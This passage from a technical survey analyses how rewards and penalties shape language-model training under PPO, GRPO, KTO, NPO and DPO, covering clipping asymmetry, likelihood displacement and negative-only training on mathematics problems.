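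Part of it comes from clipping. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several steps on each batch without letting the policy move too far. Let ρ be an action's current probability divided by its probability when the policy chose it. In a language model, each token is an action. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximizes

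min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε = 0.2, a positive advantage gives no further incentive once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a negative one gives none once ρ is below 0.8.

The limits on the probability ratio, 1.2 and 0.8, are equally far from 1, but they correspond to log-probability changes of +0.18 and −0.22, so a penalty can change the log-probability about 22% more than a reward can. If ten successive batches each move a rare token exactly to its limit, rewards multiply its probability by 6.2, while penalties divide it by 9.3.

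Although PPO's clipping limits leave penalties more room, it gives rewards more weight within those limits once updates have moved the tokens' probabilities in the intended direction. The gradient of ρA is ρA∇log π, so the weight on a reward grows as ρ rises, and the weight on a penalty shrinks as ρ falls. Just before the limits, these weights are 1.2 and 0.8 for advantages of equal size. Neither difference applies on the first step of a batch, when ρ = 1. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρ past a limit, but updates on other tokens can still carry it further. If a rewarded token has instead lost probability, clipping leaves its gradient intact.

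Schulman and colleagues also tried limits that were symmetric in log-probability and found them no better than the standard ones. They compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The standard limits averaged 0.82 and training with no limits or penalty averaged −0.39, so on those tasks having some limit mattered far more than whether it was symmetric.

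Language models have many more actions than simulated robots, and most are improbable. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong on training a reasoning model, argues that the upper limit is too tight for rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 is unrestricted because its limit, 1.08, is higher than any probability can be. In the team's runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability, also fell quickly, and its responses to some questions became nearly identical.

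The team raised the upper limit to 1.28 but kept the lower one at 0.8, because loosening it would let penalties push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. In log-probability the limits are now +0.25 and −0.22, so a reward can raise a token slightly more than a penalty can lower it. A token rewarded to the limit in every batch needs 16 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. When the team added its changes to a 32-billion-parameter model one at a time, the higher limit raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 36% to 38%. All the changes together raised it from 30% to 50%, so the higher limit accounts for only a small part of the gain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same limits, written as 0.2 and 0.28, as typical settings for this method.

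Later experiments found effects in the same direction. In *BAPO* (2025), raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy, while loosening the lower limit reduced performance and sped up the loss of entropy. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that adjusting only the upper limit during training consistently worked better than adjusting both.

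*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hard limits with a weight that shrinks as ρ moves away from 1, and shrinks faster for penalties. Alibaba's Qwen team used the method to train its Qwen3-VL models. In the team's tests, the faster shrinking for penalties made early collapse much less likely. The team attributes this to penalties raising the logits of a huge number of irrelevant tokens. Penalties do raise those logits, but most of the tokens can still lose probability because of the squeezing effect, and shrinking the weight faster for penalties makes sense whether or not they do.

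*ASymPO* (2026) stops penalizing a token when its probability is below a floor and stops rewarding it when its probability is above a ceiling. The floor matters more because rewards already fade without a ceiling.

### GRPO and the rarer outcome

GRPO uses the same kind of clipping, but its advantages introduce a larger inequality. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question, seven correct with a reward of 1 and one wrong with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.125/0.33 = +0.38, and the wrong one gets −0.875/0.33 = −2.65. The wrong answer's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as each correct answer's, and equals all seven combined.

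When a share p of the answers is correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong answer gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight on each correct answer | Weight on each wrong answer | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

An answer gets more weight when its outcome is rare, so a model's few successes are strongly rewarded when it mostly fails, and its few failures are strongly penalized when it mostly succeeds. In a group of 64 answers, a single wrong one has a weight of −7.9. The delta rule has a similar effect even with a single learning rate. When the expected reward Q is 0.875, the prediction error from a loss is seven times as large as the error from a win. So a strong response to rare failures is not evidence that penalties have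 a separate, larger learning rate.

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that when rewards are binary, the total weight on correct answers always equals the total weight on wrong ones. If p is the fraction of answers to a question that are correct, GRPO's update is the average gradient of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, with the difference multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). The square root comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without that division the factor would be p(1 − p), and, as Lambert points out, questions with nearly unanimous results would count for less. At seven correct out of eight, the factor is 66% of its value at four out of eight. Without the division it would be 44%.

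Rewards and penalties with equal total weight don't necessarily change the model by equal amounts. A rare mistake probably contains less probable tokens than the usual correct answers, and so has larger gradients. Response length can also make the totals unequal. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer, so every answer counts equally, but *DAPO* averages over all tokens in the group, so longer answers count more. If a group has seven correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and one wrong answer of 2,000, the penalty has the same total weight as the rewards under GRPO but twice their weight under *DAPO*.

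Heckel and colleagues tested weights that favour difficult questions. In one version, a wrong answer always gets −1 and a correct one gets (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of answers to that question that are correct. A correct answer therefore gets +7 when one answer in eight is correct and +0.14 when seven are. Rewards and penalties still balance when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, GRPO makes no update, while this method penalizes all of them. On arithmetic puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model that started at about 2.5% accuracy reached about 80%, compared with 74% under GRPO. For models that already solved 30% to 40% of problems after earlier fine-tuning, the choice of method made no meaningful difference. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the extra penalties and how much from the extra weight on hard questions.

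### KTO's separate weights and NPO's fading penalty

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs, and gives the developer a separate setting for each label. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under uncertainty. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with gambles, the median participant weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

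KTO's loss for one response is λ_D[1 − σ(β(Δ − z))] if the response is desirable and λ_U[1 − σ(β(z − Δ))] if it is undesirable. Δ is again the change in log-probability since the reference model. The reference point z estimates how far the policy as a whole has diverged from that model, so a desirable response has to gain more than the general drift to count as improved. The weight on a response's log-probability gradient is

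λβs(1 − s), with s = σ(β(Δ − z))

This is largest when Δ equals z and shrinks as Δ moves away from z in either direction. The formula differs between the two labels only in λ, so λ_D and λ_U alone determine whether the objective favours rewards or penalties.

Ethayarajh and colleagues draw an analogy with human loss aversion, but by default they set the weights on desirable and undesirable responses, λ_D and λ_U, both to 1. When adjusting the weights, they recommend keeping the ratio of λ_D times the number of desirable responses to λ_U times the number of undesirable ones between 1 and 1.5. With ten undesirable responses for each desirable one and λ_U = 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. This range favours gains, whereas loss aversion gives more weight to losses. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that tasks such as preventing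 toxic output may need more weight on penalties.

In one test, they trained a model on UltraFeedback with equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, keeping the weight on undesirable responses at λ_U = 1 and varying the weight on desirable ones, λ_D. Equal weights did best on both benchmarks, with accuracy of 52.6% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard and 53.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Giving undesirable responses twice the weight (λ_D = 0.5), which is close to human loss aversion, lowered accuracy to 30.5% on BIG-Bench Hard and 47.0% on GSM8K. Giving desirable responses twice the weight (λ_D = 2) lowered it to 45.3% and 43.0%, respectively. This test therefore supports the lower end of the recommended range better than the upper end.

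KTO's λs correspond only loosely to prospect theory and to the α+ and α− of the psychological models. Loss aversion applies when an outcome falls below the reference point, and α− applies when the prediction error is negative. KTO's weights, however, depend only on the label, so a desirable response keeps the weight λ_D even when it falls below z. Ethayarajh and colleagues note this difference and suggest a further weight for such cases, but leave it to later work.

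Negative preference optimization (NPO) removes rewards altogether. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for unlearning, where a developer wants a trained model to forget particular material, such as private data. They took DPO's loss and dropped the preferred response:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−βΔ)

Its gradient is that of a plain penalty times a weight

W = 2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β)

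NPO's weight W starts at 1 and approaches zero as the response becomes unlikely. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO reduces to a plain penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, a plain penalty moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO, the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. In their language-model tests, NPO also avoided the rapid collapse that plain penalties caused.

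NPO drops the preferred response, so its penalty fades as the penalized response becomes unlikely, whereas DPO's penalty fades as the gap between the two responses widens. If both responses in a DPO pair lose the same amount of log-probability, the gap stays at zero and the penalty keeps its full weight, however improbable the rejected response has become. The table shows how much of each penalty's initial weight remains, with β = 0.1 and, for KTO, z = 0.

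| Penalty | After a loss of 20 in log-probability | After a loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 100% | 100% |
| DPO, preferred response unchanged | 24% | 1.3% |
| DPO, preferred response down by the same amount | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 24% | 1.3% |
| KTO | 42% | 2.7% |

### The objectives side by side

In the table below, "room" means how far one batch can move a token's probability before the incentive ends. The entries describe the objectives alone and leave out the effects of the softmax and the network's shared parameters.

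| Objective | Unit | Direction of asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Weight in log-probability | None |
| DPO | Sensitivity of the loss to probability | Towards whichever response of the pair is less probable, usually the rejected one late in training |
| AdaDPO, as tested | Weight in log-probability | Towards the preferred response once it has gained on the rejected one, by up to 2 to 1 |
| Bounded-DPO | Weight in log-probability | Towards the preferred response, increasingly as the rejected one becomes rare |
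| Pairwise reward model | Weight on the score | None |
| PPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | Room in log-probability | Towards penalties, 0.22 against 0.18 |
| PPO or GRPO, limits 0.8 and 1.28 | Room in log-probability | Towards rewards, 0.25 against 0.22 |
| GRPO, binary rewards | Weight on each response | Towards the rarer outcome |
| GRPO, binary rewards | Total weight on each outcome | None |
| KTO, default settings | Maximum weight on each response | None; the recommended range gives desirable responses up to 1.5 times the total weight |
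| NPO | Weight in log-probability | Penalties only, fading as the response becomes unlikely |

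## What happens to preferred and rejected responses during training

DPO's loss can improve while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, and this happens in most published records of DPO runs. The rejected response's probability falls more, so the reward for the preferred response appears only as a slower decline in its probability.

### Log-probabilities in DPO runs

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion, on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they repeatedly measured the log-probability of the preferred response, the rejected response, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, and unrelated texts. The rephrasings never appeared in training, so any change in their log-probability came from updates on other text.

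Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised their log-probability throughout training, from about −130 to −90. Under DPO, all of the tracked responses lost probability. Preferred responses still fell more slowly than their rephrasings, and rejected responses fell faster than theirs, so each label had its intended effect relative to similar text. The decline was steeper when the model had more supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

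The lost probability went to outputs that the model already considered likely. At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at that point in training. The total over the response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger gain than that of the preferred responses under supervised fine-tuning. Such a rise is expected under the squeezing effect. The total is better understood as a measure of how certain the model is about the next token than as the log-probability of one fixed answer, because the model predicts each token from the preferred response up to that position, and its top token can change between measurements.

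Other records show changes in the same direction but of very different sizes. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) followed GPT-2 Medium through 1,000 epochs on just 100 pairs. Mouiche and Bahi trained newer models for five or six epochs. The table gives changes in average log-probability on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues.

| Model | Preferred response | Rejected response | Preferred loss as a share of rejected loss |
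|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −61.1 | −178.0 | 34% |
| Pythia-410M | −11.9 | −26.4 | 45% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.2 | −10.5 | 60% |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 7% |

The two models with 7 billion parameters behaved very differently, so size alone does not determine how far preferred responses fall. LLaMA-7B's rejected responses barely changed either. Mouiche and Bahi used the same learning rate for every model, so LLaMA-7B may not have trained far enough for the effect to appear. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, its preferred responses rose by 1.1.

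Most of these models are also old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Pythia and LLaMA-7B from 2023. Frontier models in 2026 are much larger and train on more varied data, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in them.

Whether preferred responses appear to gain or lose probability can depend on when in training they are measured. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and found that the preferred responses first gained probability slowly and then lost it, while the rejected ones fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that handles images as well as text, with the preferred responses starting to decline after about 1,000 steps. Ren attributes the late decline to stronger squeezing, which occurs because the rejected responses have become unlikely by then.

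When a response's log-probability falls during training, the drop may not be spread evenly across its tokens. In tests that included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced a significant part of the drop to outlier tokens whose probability decreases sharply. A response's log-probability can therefore fall substantially while most of its tokens remain about as likely as before.

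DPO's loss does not require the fall to stop. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) studied a case where every response has its own free parameter and belongs to only one pair. They proved that a policy minimizes the loss if the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero and each preferred response keeps some probability, however little. Almost all the probability can then go to responses that never appeared in training. Raising β slows the approach to such a policy but does not rule it out. The proof shows what the loss permits, but a real run may stop long before reaching such a policy or settle on a better one. Cho and colleagues did see DPO drive the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses towards zero in a toy model.

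### Likelihood displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this pattern, which is usually called likelihood displacement. The name comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which defines displacement as a decrease in both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses over training. The paper calls displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

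Earlier explanations for the fall in the preferred response's probability were limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues ruled out the last two by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO ten times, each time on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

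| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
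| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, probability mostly moved between spellings of the same answer, which is harmless. But when they had similar meanings, some probability moved to the opposite answer. The result also held without the supervised stage and with another preference loss instead of DPO.

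These results seem to conflict with the three-output example, in which rewarding B and penalizing C in the same context raised B. That example had a separate parameter for each logit. A language model instead computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logits of all tokens at once, with the largest increases for tokens whose unembeddings point in that direction.

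A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the hidden state is a single number for how negative the answer should be, and the unembeddings are +1 for "No", +2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is −1, so the training step lowers the hidden state. Lowering it by 0.5 changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". If the three probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become about 0.738, 0.026 and 0.236. The loss falls because "Never" loses a larger share of its probability than "No" does.

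Razin and colleagues proved a general result for one-token answers. Writing W for an unembedding, with + for the preferred token and − for the rejected one, the pressure on the preferred token's log-probability is more strongly downward the larger this quantity is:

W₊·W₋ + Σ_z π(z) W_z·(W₊ − W₋)

The first term measures how similar the preferred and rejected tokens are. The sum covers all other tokens and is large when likely tokens lie in the direction of the step.

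### Which pairs cause the fall

For longer responses, the hidden vectors also matter. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall. If the vectors H₊ and H₋ both have length 10 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the score is 90 − 100 = −10. If H₋ instead has length 15, the score is 135 − 100 = 35. Longer responses add up more vectors, so pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score high.

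Jian and colleagues reached a condition of the same form by a different route. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For a small DPO step on one pair, the preferred response loses probability when

g₊·g₋ > ‖g₊‖²

Training can lower the probability of a preferred response only if its gradient, g₊, points in a similar direction to the rejected response's gradient, g₋, and is smaller. Improbable tokens produce large gradients, so this condition becomes easier to meet as training makes the rejected response less likely. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B run, ‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋ was positive while the probability of the preferred responses was rising and turned negative when it began to fall.

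Jian and colleagues also state that the preferred response always gains more probability, or loses less, than the rejected one. This is true of log-probability but can fail for probability itself. For example, if a preferred response with probability 0.5 loses 1% of its probability and a rejected one with probability 0.1 loses 2%, the gap in log-probability widens, but the preferred response loses 0.005 in probability and the rejected one only 0.002.

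A curve averaged over thousands of pairs doesn't show which pairs caused the probability of preferred responses to fall, because training on each pair also changes the model's responses to other prompts. To narrow down the cause, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained each model separately on each subset. For every model they tested, the probability of the preferred responses fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring subset. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict the fall.

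Interference between pairs may also contribute. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of others similar in meaning, and lowered that of the rejected response. When an update included many pairs, their gradients also affected related responses in other pairs, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. The single-pair result is compatible with the one-prompt experiments, which ran for many steps and included pairs of very similar answers. In Razin and colleagues' theory, too, one pair can be enough to lower the preferred response's probability, and more pairs can lower it further.

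### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Displacement had serious consequences when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a second model classified each response as a refusal or a compliant answer. The researchers always labeled a refusal as preferred over a compliant answer, and they used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

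On the training prompts, DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. No part of the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. Each model was trained only on responses it had written itself, so sampling from the starting model did not prevent displacement.

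For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the same pair rewarded one refusal and penalized another. Refusal rates fell after training, but a penalty that outweighs the reward isn't enough to explain the drop. Razin and colleagues also trained models on only the pairs with two compliant answers, and refusal rates fell again. If penalties simply outweighed rewards, compliance should have become rarer. Which kind of response becomes more likely therefore depends on how the network represents the responses as well as on the labels.

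Their remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Adding a supervised term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement.

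Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so part of the benefit of filtering probably comes from removing pairs that do not contrast refusing with complying. Filtering by score needs no refusal labels, but it discards 85% to 95% of the dataset, which is a serious drawback when good pairs are scarce.

### Later methods for keeping the preferred response up

Mouiche and Bahi compared their gate on improbable rejected responses with three other changes to the loss. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Cal-DPO pushes each response's change in log-probability toward a target value. DPO-Shift reduces the weight on all rejected responses by the same factor. The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF.

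| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Change in gap | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | 14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | 7.8 | −3.0 |
| DPO with gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | 8.5 | −1.4 |

Ranking the methods only by the gap between preferred and rejected responses would put DPO-Shift and standard DPO first, although both made preferred and unrelated responses much less likely. IPO and the gated version reached the same gap but had very different effects on unrelated text. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as the gated version without singling out improbable responses, so the comparison does not show that singling them out is necessary.

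With the gate, preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that the answers also improved is weaker. On 30 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, gated versions of the methods won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with the ungated ones.

Jian and colleagues tackled the problem by continuing supervised training during preference training and adding a penalty whenever the rejected response's gradient is longer than the preferred one's. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 35.4% after DPO and 49.3% with the new method. Llama-3.2-1B scored 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%, respectively. The extra supervised training may account for some of these gains.

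In a smaller test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They trained it to prefer the five most likely correct answers to five incorrect ones, leaving the model's most likely answer out of both groups. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the answer left out also gained. A rise in the probability of preferred responses therefore doesn't show that only those responses gained.

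*ACPO*, the method for models that handle images, applies the restraint only to the rejected response, which kept the preferred response's probability from declining late in training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* instead adds a regularization term to DPO that limits the effect of outlier tokens. With this term, the preferred responses stayed about as likely as before.

### Displacement in GRPO

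GRPO trains on the model's own recent samples, which should restrain squeezing. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for displacement in GRPO with a cleaner test than a training curve. For each mathematics question, they took a fresh copy of the model, sampled eight answers, made a single update and measured the change in the correct answers' log-probability. They then repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero, so the two updates differed only in the penalties.

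The likelihood of correct answers generally rose much more when the update did not penalize incorrect ones, and on many questions it rose several times as much. With penalties, correct answers to a considerable share of questions became less likely than before for DeepSeek-1.5B. Deng and colleagues use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for both these falls and negligible gains. On some questions for Qwen-Math-1.5B, however, correct answers gained more with penalties.

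The smallest gains came on questions where a wrong answer was almost right, or was right but in the wrong format. Such an answer shares most of its reasoning with the correct ones, so penalizing all its tokens also makes the shared steps less likely. This matches what Razin and colleagues found for similar pairs in DPO. Deng and colleagues propose weakening the penalty on the tokens where it most harms correct answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search tool. It identifies the same danger from similar answers, and also from wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability, because these have a disproportionate influence on the update.

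### Separating the two parts of an update

A training curve shows only the combined effect of rewards and penalties. If the log-probability of a preferred response falls by 10, the rewards might have added 5 and the penalties removed 15, or the rewards might have added almost nothing and the penalties removed about 10. Wang and colleagues separate the two effects with a method they call endpoint probing.

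They first train a model to the end and let it answer a set of held-out prompts x′. These final answers, y_end, are the endpoints. They then go back to checkpoints saved during training and compute the endpoint loss, which is the average of −log π(y_end | x′) at that checkpoint. For any part L of the training objective, the endpoint-probing score is the inner product of two gradients:

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

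To a first approximation, a training step on L with learning rate η lowers the endpoint loss by ηδ. A positive score means this part of the update moves the model towards its final answers, and a negative score means it moves the model away.

Because gradients add, the scores of the positive and negative parts add up to the score of the whole gradient. In a model with two parameters, suppose the endpoint loss has gradient (−2, 1), the positive part is (−1, 0) and the negative part is (1, 1). The positive part scores 2, the negative part scores −1, and the whole gradient, (0, 1), scores 1. Wang and colleagues found that the scores correlated almost perfectly with the actual change in endpoint loss after one step in both DPO and PPO.

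The DPO experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, both trained on UltraFeedback. With Pythia-2.8B and held-out prompts from the same dataset, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect in that direction. With prompts from HH-RLHF, which lie outside the training distribution, the positive part initially moved the model towards its final answers, while the negative part moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B went through a similar transition.

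Squeezing would produce the late role of the negative part, since the endpoints are the answers the model builds from its most likely tokens. But it does not explain why the same effect did not appear on prompts from the training distribution. Wang and colleagues suggest that penalties may help preferences carry over to new kinds of prompts.

A part with a negative score can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the negative part early in training, or the positive part late, the model's win rate fell. Yet they got better results than standard DPO with a schedule that starts with only rewards and gradually shifts to only penalties. These findings are hard to reconcile because the schedule also weakens each part in the phase when removing it lowered the win rate. The gradual change may matter, and so may the doubled weight that the schedule puts on whichever part remains.

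In PPO, the positive part moved Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B towards their final answers throughout training, and the negative part moved them away by slightly more. The whole update therefore scored just below zero. Most of it pointed in directions unrelated to the endpoints, so the low score does not mean the update was weak. GRPO gave a similar result when Wang and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B, a small model from 2026, to call software functions. The negative part largely offset the positive part, and the total fluctuated around zero.

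Wang and colleagues interpret the offsetting as a sign that penalties keep the model exploring alternatives. The scores are consistent with that but cannot establish whether the alternatives are better, because the endpoint is just where the model ended up, which need not be an improvement. The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the runs used AdamW, and the PPO and GRPO scores leave out the KL penalty. The scores therefore describe the immediate effect of each part at a given checkpoint, but not how the model would have turned out if one part had been removed.

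*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compared the gradients from positive and negative advantages with the whole current update instead of with the final answers. The positive gradient was 122% as long as the whole gradient, and the negative one 92%. But the negative gradient was closer to the whole in direction, at an average angle of 28.0° against 40.5°. So penalties can dominate the direction of individual updates, even though only rewards pulled consistently towards the final answers in the PPO and GRPO runs that Wang and colleagues probed.

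## Experiments that train on only rewarded or only penalized responses

Several teams have trained models with only rewards or only penalties to see how the models turn out. Most of these experiments used mathematics or code, where a program can label each response, and none of the language models had more than 8 billion parameters.

### Negative-only training on mathematics problems

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, gave each response a reward of +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. They updated the model only on correct responses in positive-only runs and only on wrong responses in negative-only runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight responses per problem, and compared the results with those of PPO and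 GRPO.

They scored the models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At high k, the score shows whether the model can still find a correct solution at all, so it falls when the model's answers become less varied. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they sampled 256 attempts per problem and calculated the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one. If two of the 256 are correct, pass@128 is about 75%. The table gives the results on the MATH test problems.

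| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Positive-only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Negative-only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 94.7% | 96.3% |

Positive-only training improved the model's score on the first attempt but made its outputs less varied. With more than eight attempts, the trained model scored well below the untrained model on MATH and the AMC23 competition. On AIME 2025 the two were nearly level until 256 attempts, when the untrained model moved ahead. Negative-only training improved the first-attempt score almost as much as GRPO did, and did not lower the score at 256 attempts. On AIME 2025 it scored 53.3% at 256 attempts, compared with 50.0% for GRPO, a difference of one problem out of 30. The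 entropy of the model's outputs stayed close to its starting level under negative-only training and fell quickly under positive-only training.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before it answers, with this "thinking" mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the original model with thinking switched on. Positive-only training did not improve accuracy. The model clearly had the skill already, so this experiment tests how well each kind of feedback brings out an existing ability, which is easier than teaching a new one.

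With negative-only training, performance declined noticeably after several hundred steps. Including correct responses at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones prevented the decline. The model trained this way matched PPO's 76.6% accuracy with one attempt per problem and still reached 96.7% with 256 attempts.

### How penalties can teach a correct answer

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the model's prior, meaning how likely it already was to give each answer. Penalizing a wrong answer makes the others more likely, in proportion to their existing probabilities, so a correct answer that was already fairly likely benefits. The probabilities of words that the model predicts with near certainty, such as those required by grammar, barely change. The updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

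The two kinds of training are also closer than they look. For a single problem, the positive-only loss is minus the total probability of all correct responses, and the negative-only loss is the total probability of all wrong ones. These totals add up to 1, so

negative-only loss = 1 + positive-only loss

and the two losses have exactly the same gradient. Take outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and suppose only C is correct. Positive-only training rewards C in a tenth of the samples, which gives average pushes on the three logits of −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. Negative-only training penalizes A in 60% of the samples and B in 30%, and the average pushes are again −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09.

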